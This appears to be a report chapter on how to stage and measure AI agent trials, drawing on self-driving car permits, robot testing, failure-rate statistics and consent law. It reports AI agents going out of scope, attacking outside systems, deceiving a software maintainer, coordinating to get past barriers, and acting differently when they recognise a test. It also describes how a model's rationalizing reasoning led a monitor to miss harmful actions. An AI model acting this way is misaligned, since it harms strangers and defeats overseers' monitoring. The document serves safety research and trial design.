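A closed track replaces the simulated car and road with real ones. Mcity, which the University of Michigan opened in Ann Arbor in 2015, has streets, junctions, traffic lights and a roundabout, but no public traffic. Testers on such a track can send a dummy pedestrian into the road at the same moment in every run and compare two versions of the driving software. They can also find physical faults that may not show up in a simulator, such as a camera dazzled by low sun or brakes that respond late on a wet surface.

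Tests on a track will not reveal problems that nobody thought to stage. The pedestrians are dummies or staff who follow a plan, and the other drivers know they are near a test car. Developers who repeatedly use the same track may also unintentionally tune the software to it. Michigan researchers have added variety by inserting simulated vehicles into what a real car's software perceives as it drives around Mcity. The car can collide with these vehicles without damaging anything, but the simulated drivers are only as realistic as the model behind them.

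Before its self-driving cars use public roads in California, a manufacturer must test them in controlled conditions that resemble each operating domain "as closely as practicable" and reasonably conclude that they are safe in each domain. The manufacturer makes this judgment itself, and the rule does not list manoeuvres that a car must perform successfully.

### California's permit stages

California adopted its current rules in April 2026. For ordinary-sized cars, they set these stages on public roads:

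| Stage | Main conditions for starting | Who supervises | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with a safety driver | Closed testing, a safety case, and proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages | A trained driver in the driver's seat | May ride free |
| Driverless tests | 50,000 miles with a safety driver across the operating domain | Remote staff | May ride free |
| Driverless public service | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver | Remote staff | May pay |

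At every stage, the company submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. Heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles at each testing stage instead of 50,000, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

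A safety driver must have completed the company's training, have a good driving record and be able to take over immediately. These conditions help select suitable drivers but do not keep them attentive. A safety driver was present in the fatal Tempe crash of March 2018. Three months later, a Waymo test driver fell asleep at the wheel, accidentally turned off the self-driving software and crashed (Coren, 2018, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*). The supervisor caused that crash, so a takeover control also needs to be hard to use by mistake.

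In driverless tests, the company must monitor every car continuously over a network with a backup. Its remote staff must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop, answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and order the fleet out of an emergency zone within two minutes. Thirty seconds is far too long to prevent a collision, so the car has to handle sudden dangers alone. The remote staff mostly help once it is stuck or in the way.

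Companies need new approval to widen the domain, for example by adding a type of road or an area, changing the hours, removing a weather restriction, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Before applying, they normally have to complete another 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. In November 2025, the state extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported.

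California's list of changes that require a new application does not include software updates. Companies therefore don't have to reapply after every small repair, but an update can also change how a car drives. The equivalent for an AI agent is a new model, which can matter more than any change in access. AISI's open internet connection caused no known harm until the institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with it. An agent trial that used California's list would have to add a change of model to it.

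### The UN's combined method

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a driverless system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must demonstrate this through "simulation, track testing, and real-world trials" (UN News, 2026).

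The method combines these tests with an audit, a safety case and monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft that called for periodic independent audits of how a company manages safety, from development to use on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says manufacturers also had to show that their test methods, including simulators, were credible, and to report significant incidents in service.

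Each part can expose faults that another misses. Track results can show that a simulator overstates how well the car brakes, and road tests add people whose behaviour nobody planned. Monitoring in service can reveal rare faults and problems that appear when roads or software change. An audit examines the company rather than the car, including whether warnings reach the people who can act on them. Testing the model could not have revealed the reporting gap that kept OpenAI's leaders from learning about the agents' message board, but an audit might have.

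In a session recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This makes it harder for a company to prepare its cars for a known test, but it gives auditors more discretion, and two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but said they should not count as "the definitive validation of this technology".

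### How California withdrew access

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over usually reduces danger, but the system had not recognised that a person was under the car.

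On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service with immediate effect. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage.

California's DMV took a narrower step against Waymo on 11 November 2026, barring its driverless cars from freeways but letting them keep operating in cities. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and that another had apparently tried to get past Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, and Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Since those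 measures did not solve the problem, the DMV has good reason to ask for stronger evidence this time.

Waymo said the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV can impose an immediate restriction if a severe injury is substantially likely before it finishes investigating. Organisers of an agent trial could adopt the same rule for near-misses and remove the relevant access before they investigate.

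The DMV's order barring Waymo's robotaxis from California freeways applies to its driverless-testing permit as well as its public service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so Waymo cannot show that a fix works by running driverless tests there. It will presumably have to rely on simulation, test tracks and drives with a safety driver.

Waymo also paused its freeway rides outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This made sense because a fault in recognising closures would probably affect cars in other states too. A company that finds a serious fault in an agent should likewise check every other trial that uses the same model.

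A partial ban keeps a useful service running and lets the company continue learning from it, but it is possible only if the operator can switch off one kind of access without the rest. Waymo, for example, can keep its cars off freeways by changing their routes. If an agent uses one password for every system, its operator can only allow full access or none, so organisers should give the agent a separate credential for each function.

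### Testing a robot in parts

Robot developers can test in stages between a full simulation and a working machine. In software-in-the-loop testing, they run the robot's real control software with a simulated machine. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect some real hardware, such as a controller or a gripper, to a simulation of everything else.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot whose controller works in a simulated warehouse but closes a real gripper on a real load inside a guarded cell. Instruments record the gripper's force and the timing of each command, and a safety relay trips if the force exceeds a limit. The test can reveal a gripper that squeezes too hard or a command that arrives late, but not what would happen if the robot touched a person or if delays combined in ways the testers had not tried.

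Testers can easily overlook timing. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that passes a large set of simulated tests, then makes unsafe contact in reality because the simulator modelled an ideal gripper and a perfectly regular clock. Language models make timing problems harder to manage because their response time can vary between steps. A tester should delay the model's replies and check that the machine remains safe while it waits.

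Singh and colleagues also argue that a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. A million successful grasps in simulation cannot make up for a missing force measurement. Even complete force measurements may be useless for a safety claim if the testers have lost the record of how they calibrated the sensor.

An agent that runs laboratory instruments could go through similar stages:

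| Stage for a car | Equivalent in a laboratory |
|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent sends its commands to imitation instruments |
| Closed track | Real instruments handle water instead of chemicals, with nobody in reach |
| Safety driver | Real samples, with a technician beside the stop button |
| Driverless test | Low-hazard procedures run overnight, with remote monitoring |

### Physical limits and stops

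The safest limits on a machine apply regardless of what the agent orders. Suppose a robot arm takes half a second to stop after a sensor detects someone approaching. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. An arm moving towards them at 1 metre per second can travel up to another 0.5 metres, so the sensor must react when they are at least 1.3 metres apart. Slowing the arm to 0.25 metres per second reduces this distance to about 0.9 metres. A real installation needs an extra margin for sensor error and the reach of the person's arm.

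Force limits reduce the harm if a robot arm touches someone despite other precautions. The limits have to account for the tool, since a force that is harmless through a padded gripper can drive a needle into a hand.

An interlock prevents an action unless a condition holds. A centrifuge with an interlock will not spin while its lid is open, and a robot in a guarded cell halts when somebody opens the gate. An emergency stop is a last resort because it relies on a person to notice the danger and reach the button. Engineers can design the stop to cut the power at once or to bring the machine to a controlled halt first. The controlled halt is usually better for an arm carrying something.

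A safety limit on a machine is not a barrier if the agent can change it. A speed limit in a settings file that the agent can edit gives little protection, whereas a relay that the agent has no connection to will work even if the agent misunderstands everything. Control over resets matters just as much, because an agent that is good at recovering from errors may treat a tripped interlock as another error to clear. Organisers should require a person at the machine to check it and reset the interlock.

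The European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. This gives manufacturers another reason to leave the safety function to a simple device and use AI only for the work.

### Language models with robots and instruments

In 2025, Andon Labs, which ran the shop trials, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner in office tasks related to delivering butter. The best model succeeded 40% of the time, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. Newer models may do much better. The trial was safe despite frequent failures because the robot was small and slow, and the models chose from simple commands instead of controlling its motors directly.

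Laboratories have since connected models to more capable equipment. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* presents a specification for letting agents operate any device with a programmable interface. Anthropic began developing the standard with the Janelia research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and is sharing it with selected laboratories and manufacturers before making it open source.

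The standard's central part is a driver, a program that translates between a computer and a device. It offers simple commands to read or write values, such as a temperature. Users can add facts missing from the code, such as a robot arm's weight, in ordinary language, either by typing or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. For a robot arm, these limits might restrict its speed and angles.

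The agent can send commands one at a time or write a script that combines several. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser without further reasoning by the model.

Learning by trial and error is reasonable with a low-powered laser, but not with a heavy robot arm next to a person. A script that results from this learning is easier to supervise than the learning itself, because a technician can read it and run it on an imitation device first. But a fixed script may keep running when something unexpected happens, unless its author included a check for it.

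Anthropic reports encouraging early results from its partners:

| Organisation | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra, a quantum computing company | Developed a controller for a laser system | It regained the laser's required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Coordinated instruments and cameras on three incompatible computers | Dose-response experiments ran about three times faster |
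| University of Washington | Watched a DNA-copying procedure | It halted the procedure at the right moment |
| Genentech, a biotechnology company | Helped to automate a protein measurement | Researchers had to explain that foam in the samples was causing the errors |

These results show that the agents can be useful, but they provide little evidence about safety. Anthropic and its partners selected the examples, and the results do not include how often an agent gave a command that could have damaged equipment or hurt someone. The acceptable failure rate also depends on the machine. A person can step in when the laser controller fails, which happens seven times in 1,000, but the same rate would be unacceptable for a robot that has to avoid people.

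In the Genentech case, Claude mistook the errors for software bugs, although only a physical correction could fix them. An agent that makes this mistake may keep rewriting its code while the real problem gets worse. Anthropic says Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, so the person watching should know the equipment well.

The reliability of the safety limits in the reference file also depends on who wrote them and where the software enforces them. If a user gives the wrong weight for an arm, the agent may plan movements that are too fast for it. If the agent can run code on the same computer, it may be able to bypass the driver through the device's original interface. Organisers should block that route and repeat the most important limits in the hardware.

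### Where the comparison with cars fails

A self-driving car has a bounded task, which it carries out by steering, braking, accelerating and signalling. When it meets a closed road, it can wait, find another street or wrongly drive in, as Waymo's cars did, but it does not try to get the road reopened by emailing the contractor a false instruction.

AI agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it, as Anthropic warned after the summer's incidents. Suppose an agent has to finish an experiment by morning and its liquid handler jams. It could report the fault, but it could also log in to another team's machine or raise a limit on the motor. A list of permitted roads and speeds describes most of what a self-driving car can do, but no comparable list exists for an agent that can write programs, because each program may give it new actions.

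Two other assumptions behind the car stages are weaker for agents. A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a car does not drive more carefully because it recognises a test track. OpenAI's agents also worked together to get past a barrier, which the cars in a fleet do not do even though they share software.

The comparison with self-driving cars works best for an agent that can send a machine only a short list of commands, each within fixed physical limits. Testers can study those commands much as they study a car's manoeuvres. If the agent can also run code and connect to a network, testers need the containment used in cybersecurity tests as well.

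## How much a clean record proves

A short trial in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence for widening an agent's access. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of five will still get through ten runs without misbehaving about 11% of the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of causing a bad event in every run, and no run affects another. The chance of a clean run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

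(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, is the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad events after *n* independent runs without one.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Bad events the bound still allows in 1,000 customer complaints |
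|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. The chance that the rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it depends on what the testers knew about the agent beforehand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, one bad event raises the 3 to about 4.7, so one failure in 300 runs gives an upper bound of 1.6%.

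Organisers can use the rule in reverse to work out how many runs a trial needs. A shop that could tolerate one wrong refund in 200 would need about 600 clean runs before it could be confident that its agent met that standard.

### Deaths and injuries on the road

The same arithmetic shows why test driving alone cannot prove that self-driving cars rarely kill people. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show a fatality rate no worse than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

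Even this is a minimum. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass the test only 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances for cars that sometimes fail:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the cars never fail | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
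| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileages in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Rates of more common events take fewer miles to measure because the precision of a rate depends mainly on how many events testers have counted. Measuring any of these rates to within 20% takes about 96 events, and 96 injuries occur over a much shorter distance than 96 deaths.

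California requires 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a company can test without one. If those miles passed without an injury crash, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be 60 per million miles. Waymo's *Safety Impact* puts the human rate at 3.77 in the areas where its cars operate, about a sixteenth of that bound. The required miles can reveal common faults, but evidence that injuries will be rare has to come from other parts of the company's safety case.

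By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers. They had 0.01 crashes per million miles that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, a 95% reduction. But Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths alone.

Counting injury crashes made it possible to judge Waymo's cars much earlier. In ten million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about seven, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Human drivers would have only about two crashes with a death or serious injury in that distance, so cars with the same rate would have none about 12% of the time.

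An independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars in Waymo's own data drove only on urban roads the company had already mapped.

A record applies only to the conditions that produced it. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) responded to Kalra and Paddock's figures by pointing out that autonomous cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it could not show how the cars would behave at the freeway closure that led California to restrict them in November.

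Testers also cannot assume that a low rate of common accidents means a low rate of rare ones. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Their crashes are therefore a different mix from human drivers' crashes, so the usual ratio of injuries to deaths may not apply. Similarly, an agent that rarely sends a badly worded email might still delete a database.

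### Failure rates in the 2026 incidents

In AISI's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten clean runs in a row would occur about one time in ten (0.79¹⁰ = 0.095). Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take 13 clean runs in a row. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

Five other models had no out-of-scope runs in a total of 44 attempts, an average of fewer than nine each. A model with nine clean runs could still go out of scope up to 28% of the time, so such a short record doesn't show that it was safer than Mythos 5. Pooling all seven models gives 10 out-of-scope runs in 122, or 8%, which is lower than the rate for Mythos 5 and higher than the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had one in 35.

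Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is tiny mainly because most runs never met the conditions that led to the attacks. The attacks required an open internet connection, a reason to look beyond the intended target, and real systems that could pass for part of the exercise. The overall rate is the product of two numbers:

overall rate = share of runs that meet the dangerous conditions × rate of harm under those conditions

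When Anthropic recreated such conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, about 19,000 times the rate in the July review. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models tested, at 12%. The simulation probably overstates these rates, but the results still show that the low overall rate was not evidence of restraint.

Anthropic doesn't know how often the dangerous conditions occur in ordinary use. Suppose they occur in one run in 1,000, and an agent causes harm in 30% of those runs. It would then cause harm in three runs out of 10,000. If wider access made the conditions ten times as common, the same agent would cause harm ten times as often.

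Counting more runs can also make the rate of harm misleadingly low. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, and the seven harmful runs known by then amount to one in 69 million. But many of those transcripts came from work that had nothing to do with hacking, so the lower rate does not mean the models were safer.

Organisers should count the runs in which the agent had a real opportunity to do the wrong thing. Suppose the online shop's parcel agent handles 300 complaints perfectly, but only 12 customers ask for refunds they should not get. The shop then has only 12 clean runs for improper refunds, so the upper bound on the failure rate for those requests is 22% instead of 1%. If the agent could only write drafts, none of the runs show how it handles a conversation after its message reaches a customer.

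Good results on one kind of task may not carry over to another. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs. The same model almost never tried to get past its sandbox in ordinary programming tasks that it could not complete otherwise. A tester who had seen only the programming results would have had little warning of the model's behaviour in the hacking exercise.

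### Runs that depend on one another

The rule of three treats every run as a separate piece of evidence, but repeats of the same task often turn out alike. Suppose testers run each of ten tasks 30 times without a failure. If repeats of a task always had the same outcome, the 300 runs would amount to ten results, and the upper bound would be 26%.

For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per task and *ρ* measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* were 0.2, the 300 runs would be equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 7%. Testers cannot estimate *ρ* from a clean record, because every result in it is the same. They therefore learn more from running 300 different tasks once each than from running ten tasks 30 times each, provided the tasks resemble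 the work the agent will do.

In both sets of incidents, some runs were not independent. In four of Anthropic's six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in the same test, which is closer to one mistake observed four times than to four separate mistakes. In AISI's tests, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, so one agent's actions made it easier for others to go out of scope.

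The failure rate can also change during a trial if agents share what they discover. At OpenAI, agents that found a way onto the internet told others about it. Even 1,000 clean runs before such a discovery would be poor evidence about the 1,000 runs after it. Testers can make runs more independent by wiping shared storage and stopping agents from communicating. But if the finished product will let agents share notes, a trial that prevents this may underestimate the risk.

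Dependence also matters within a single run. Anthropic's research model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave it the same independent chance to stop, half of the runs would end within about 120 actions. But if the decisions are closely related, a model that has decided to continue might go on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more accurate, so organisers should not rely on an agent to stop eventually.

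### Failures that nobody notices

A run may look clean because nobody detected what went wrong. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had not noticed the intrusions. A lack of complaints from outsiders is therefore weak evidence that a trial harmed no one.

If a monitor detects only a share *d* of bad runs, the upper bound on the rate of bad runs rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *d*). With 300 apparently clean runs and a monitor that catches half of the bad ones, the bound is 2% instead of 1%. Testers can estimate *d* by planting known violations among the records, though planted violations may be easier to detect than real ones.

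Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of Mythos 5's malicious upload. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor was therefore weakest where the model had rationalized a harmful action, and a value of *d* measured on ordinary violations would have been too optimistic.

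If an agent behaves well only because it recognises a test, its clean runs are poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Better monitoring doesn't help, because the agent really did behave well in those runs.

### Hard cases and near misses

Since the number of clean runs alone is seldom enough, testers can seek out the conditions in which an agent is most likely to fail. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in one of every 1,000 ordinary runs. Three hundred ordinary runs would have only a 26% chance of including it at all. If testers instead create the situation 300 times and see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in that situation is 1%. The bound on harm from that situation in ordinary use is then 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 clean ordinary runs to reach the same bound.

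This works only if the testers think of the situation, know roughly how often it arises, and stage cases that resemble the real ones. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. No number of clean runs on its existing tests would have shown how the models behave in that situation. The company has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests.

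Waymo tested its software on hard cases by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with the software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

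Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, staged scenarios and pilot studies. They warned that uncertainty would remain even then, and said regulators should plan to revise their rules as evidence came in.

Near misses provide more evidence from the same number of runs because they are usually more common than harm. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm in Mythos 5's 43 runs. If it had counted only harm, the record would have looked clean, with an upper bound of about 7% on the rate of harm. Counting out-of-scope actions gave a rate of 21%. This rate is more useful for deciding on access because it does not depend on whether a stranger happened to notice the malicious code.

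Organisers can record blocked tool calls, refused approvals and attempts to reach systems outside the scope. They should also record failed attempts to stop a task. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into an outside machine tried to give up eight times, so a monitor tracking those attempts would have had several chances to alert someone that the test was broken. The seriousness of near misses matters as well as their number. One attempt to send money to a stranger may be a better reason to delay wider access than 50 harmless requests to a blocked website.

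### When the count should restart

A clean record applies to the particular model, configuration and set of permissions that produced it. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too little data to compare. That is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but the total could hide a bad release. If one release had twice the usual injury rate and drove five million miles, it would add only three or four crashes to a total of about 180. Waymo also assesses each release separately before using it on the road.

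Language models can change more abruptly. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Opus 4.8 caused severe harm in 39% of runs, less than half Mythos 5's rate. Versions of the same model can also differ in ways that tests don't settle. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without the exercises on blocked tasks, a choice it now calls a mistake. The released version had done slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and its employees found that version much more usable.

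Testers who restart the count can still use what they already know about the agent. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, a safety researcher argues that miles driven should add to the confidence developers already had. Suppose testers think an agent is equally likely to never commit a certain violation or to commit it in 1% of runs. After 100 clean runs, the chance that it never commits the violation rises from 50% to 73%. If earlier evidence had already put that chance at 90%, the same runs would raise it to 96%. But the 90% is hard to justify, especially for a new model, and the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

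These rules would be a cautious starting point for an agent trial:

| Change | What happens to the count |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Restart from zero |
| New tool, credential or destination | Restart for everything the change makes possible, including combinations with existing tools |
| Edited prompt or scaffold | Rerun the hard cases, and restart if the results get worse |
| Higher limit on volume | Keep the count, but recalculate how many bad events to expect |
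| Repair after a failure | Restart, and keep the failed series on record |

A prompt edit needs checking because instructions can have a large effect, as OpenAI found when it removed its confirmation policy. Rerunning the hard cases takes much less work than repeating the whole trial, though it can miss a fault that appears only in ordinary work.

Organisers should keep records of failed series because repeated attempts make a clean one more likely by chance. Suppose they require ten clean runs in a row, and their agent has a 21% chance of failing each run. After each failure, they make an ineffective repair and start again. They have about a 39% chance of completing a clean series within five attempts. Anyone who saw only that series would think the last repair had worked. Organisers should therefore decide beforehand how many runs they need, and require a longer clean series after each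 failure unless they can show they fixed its cause.

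## People outside the trial: consent, law and notification

Organisers who are confident that an agent causes fewer than one bad event in 100 runs still have to decide who may be harmed by one. When the online shop's agent pays a wrong refund, the loss falls on the shop, which chose to hold the trial, but if the agent attacks a stranger's server, it harms someone who made no such choice.

### Agreed, told or unaware

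Some people agree to take part in a trial after learning what it involves, and can leave when they like. Others know about the trial but nobody has asked for their consent, and the rest don't know about it.

Organisers can easily mistake notifying people for getting their consent. In January 2012, Facebook changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether moods spread online. The researchers treated users' acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. A journal published the study in 2014 and, after many people objected, printed an expression of concern.

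A notice is worth more if the person can act on it, which varies a great deal between the people an agent might affect:

| Person | Likely position | Way out | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer | Told, if the chat window mentions the trial | A human colleague, if the shop offers one | Ask before the conversation starts |
| Stranger who gets an email | Unaware until it arrives | Ignoring later messages | Recruit the recipients |
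| Software maintainer | Unaware, perhaps for good if the agent uses a false name | None | Ask the project first, or use one the testers own |
| Pedestrian | Told at most through public notices | None in practice | Public approval, a safety driver and insurance |

Customers have a real choice about whether to use the agent only if the alternative is tolerable. Someone who would have to wait three days for a human reply has little choice but to use it.

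The maintainer's case has a precedent that did not involve AI. In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send the Linux project deliberately flawed code changes, to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws. The researchers said they had warned the reviewers before anyone merged the code. Linux developers were still furious, and in April 2021 a senior maintainer banned contributions from the whole university. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on people, since its stated subject was the review process. Claude Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer in a similar way in AISI's test, but nobody at AISI had planned the deception, so nobody was ready to warn the maintainer.

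Asking every pedestrian to consent to a road test is impossible, so public authorities decide on their behalf by setting conditions for tests and withdrawing permits. This is weaker than personal consent, but residents can find out who gave permission and complain to them. No public authority decided on behalf of the strangers whom agents reached in the summer of 2026.

### Whether the public benefit justifies the risk

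Supporters of live trials argue that a developer who underestimates a model may release it with weak safeguards, and people will then use it to do harm on a much larger scale. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in the real world, exposing a few outsiders to a small risk now could prevent a greater risk to everybody, including those outsiders. A similar argument supports putting self-driving cars on the road early. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives over the decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

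The weak point in the argument for exposing strangers to a trial is its assumption that testers need them, since recruits and imitation sites could often take their place. The case for live access should count only the benefits it adds to the best safe test, because testers could get the rest without exposing anyone. The argument is stronger for cars, since no test track has reproduced everything that happens on a public road.

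Outsiders also bear the risk without a fair share of the benefit. They gain from safer models only if the trial's results change what the developer does or other people learn from them, while the developer gains a product to sell in any case. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that fairness depends on whether people impose similar risks on each other. Drivers do, so it is reasonable to ask each of them to accept the risk from the others. A volunteer who maintains free software doesn't expose an AI company to any risk comparable to an attack by the company's agents. Compensation would reduce this imbalance, but a company can't compensate someone it hasn't identified.

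Outsiders cannot withdraw from a trial, whereas recruits who become uneasy can leave, and if several did, the organisers would have reason to think something was wrong. A stranger can reply "Stop", as Guido van Rossum did to the AI Village, but this helps only if a person reads the reply. An objection should also apply to the whole trial, because otherwise another agent may write to the same person from a different account.

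### The rules for research on people

US federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, set conditions that address some of these objections. An ethics board must find that researchers have minimised the risks through sound design, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the knowledge the study should produce. Researchers normally need informed consent. The board can waive it if, among other conditions, the risk is no greater than in everyday life, researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must explain the study to subjects afterwards.

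One polite email from an agent would probably pass the test of everyday risk, but testers would struggle to justify a waiver of consent because they can practicably recruit recipients. A trial in which an agent sends a maintainer malicious code would fail the risk test as well. Separate US rules allow some trials of emergency treatment on patients who cannot consent, provided that the researchers consult the community, publicise the trial beforehand and have reason to expect that the treatment could help those patients. Road-test permits also let the public know about a trial in advance, but a pedestrian has no medical emergency that makes the exposure worthwhile.

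The Common Rule rarely binds an AI company, because it mainly covers research that US agencies conduct or fund. It also defines a subject as a living person about whom researchers collect information, so someone hurt by an experiment on an AI agent may not count as one. Organisers who adopt the rule's conditions voluntarily should apply them to everyone the agent might reach.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

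The European Union's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

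The Act's detailed testing conditions cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the original Act allowed companies to test such systems outside the official testing programmes, which can be complex to join.

Suppose a developer wants to try an agent that ranks job applicants at the online shop. The developer must submit a testing plan to the national authority, obtain approval and register the test. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Applicants must give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. The parcel agent at the same shop would not normally be high-risk, so the shop's customers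 would not get these protections.

Most outsiders would not count as subjects under the Act, which defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. This leaves out a stranger whom the agent contacts by mistake. A hacking exercise that strays onto the internet may fall outside the testing rules, because nobody designed it as a real-world test of a product's intended use.

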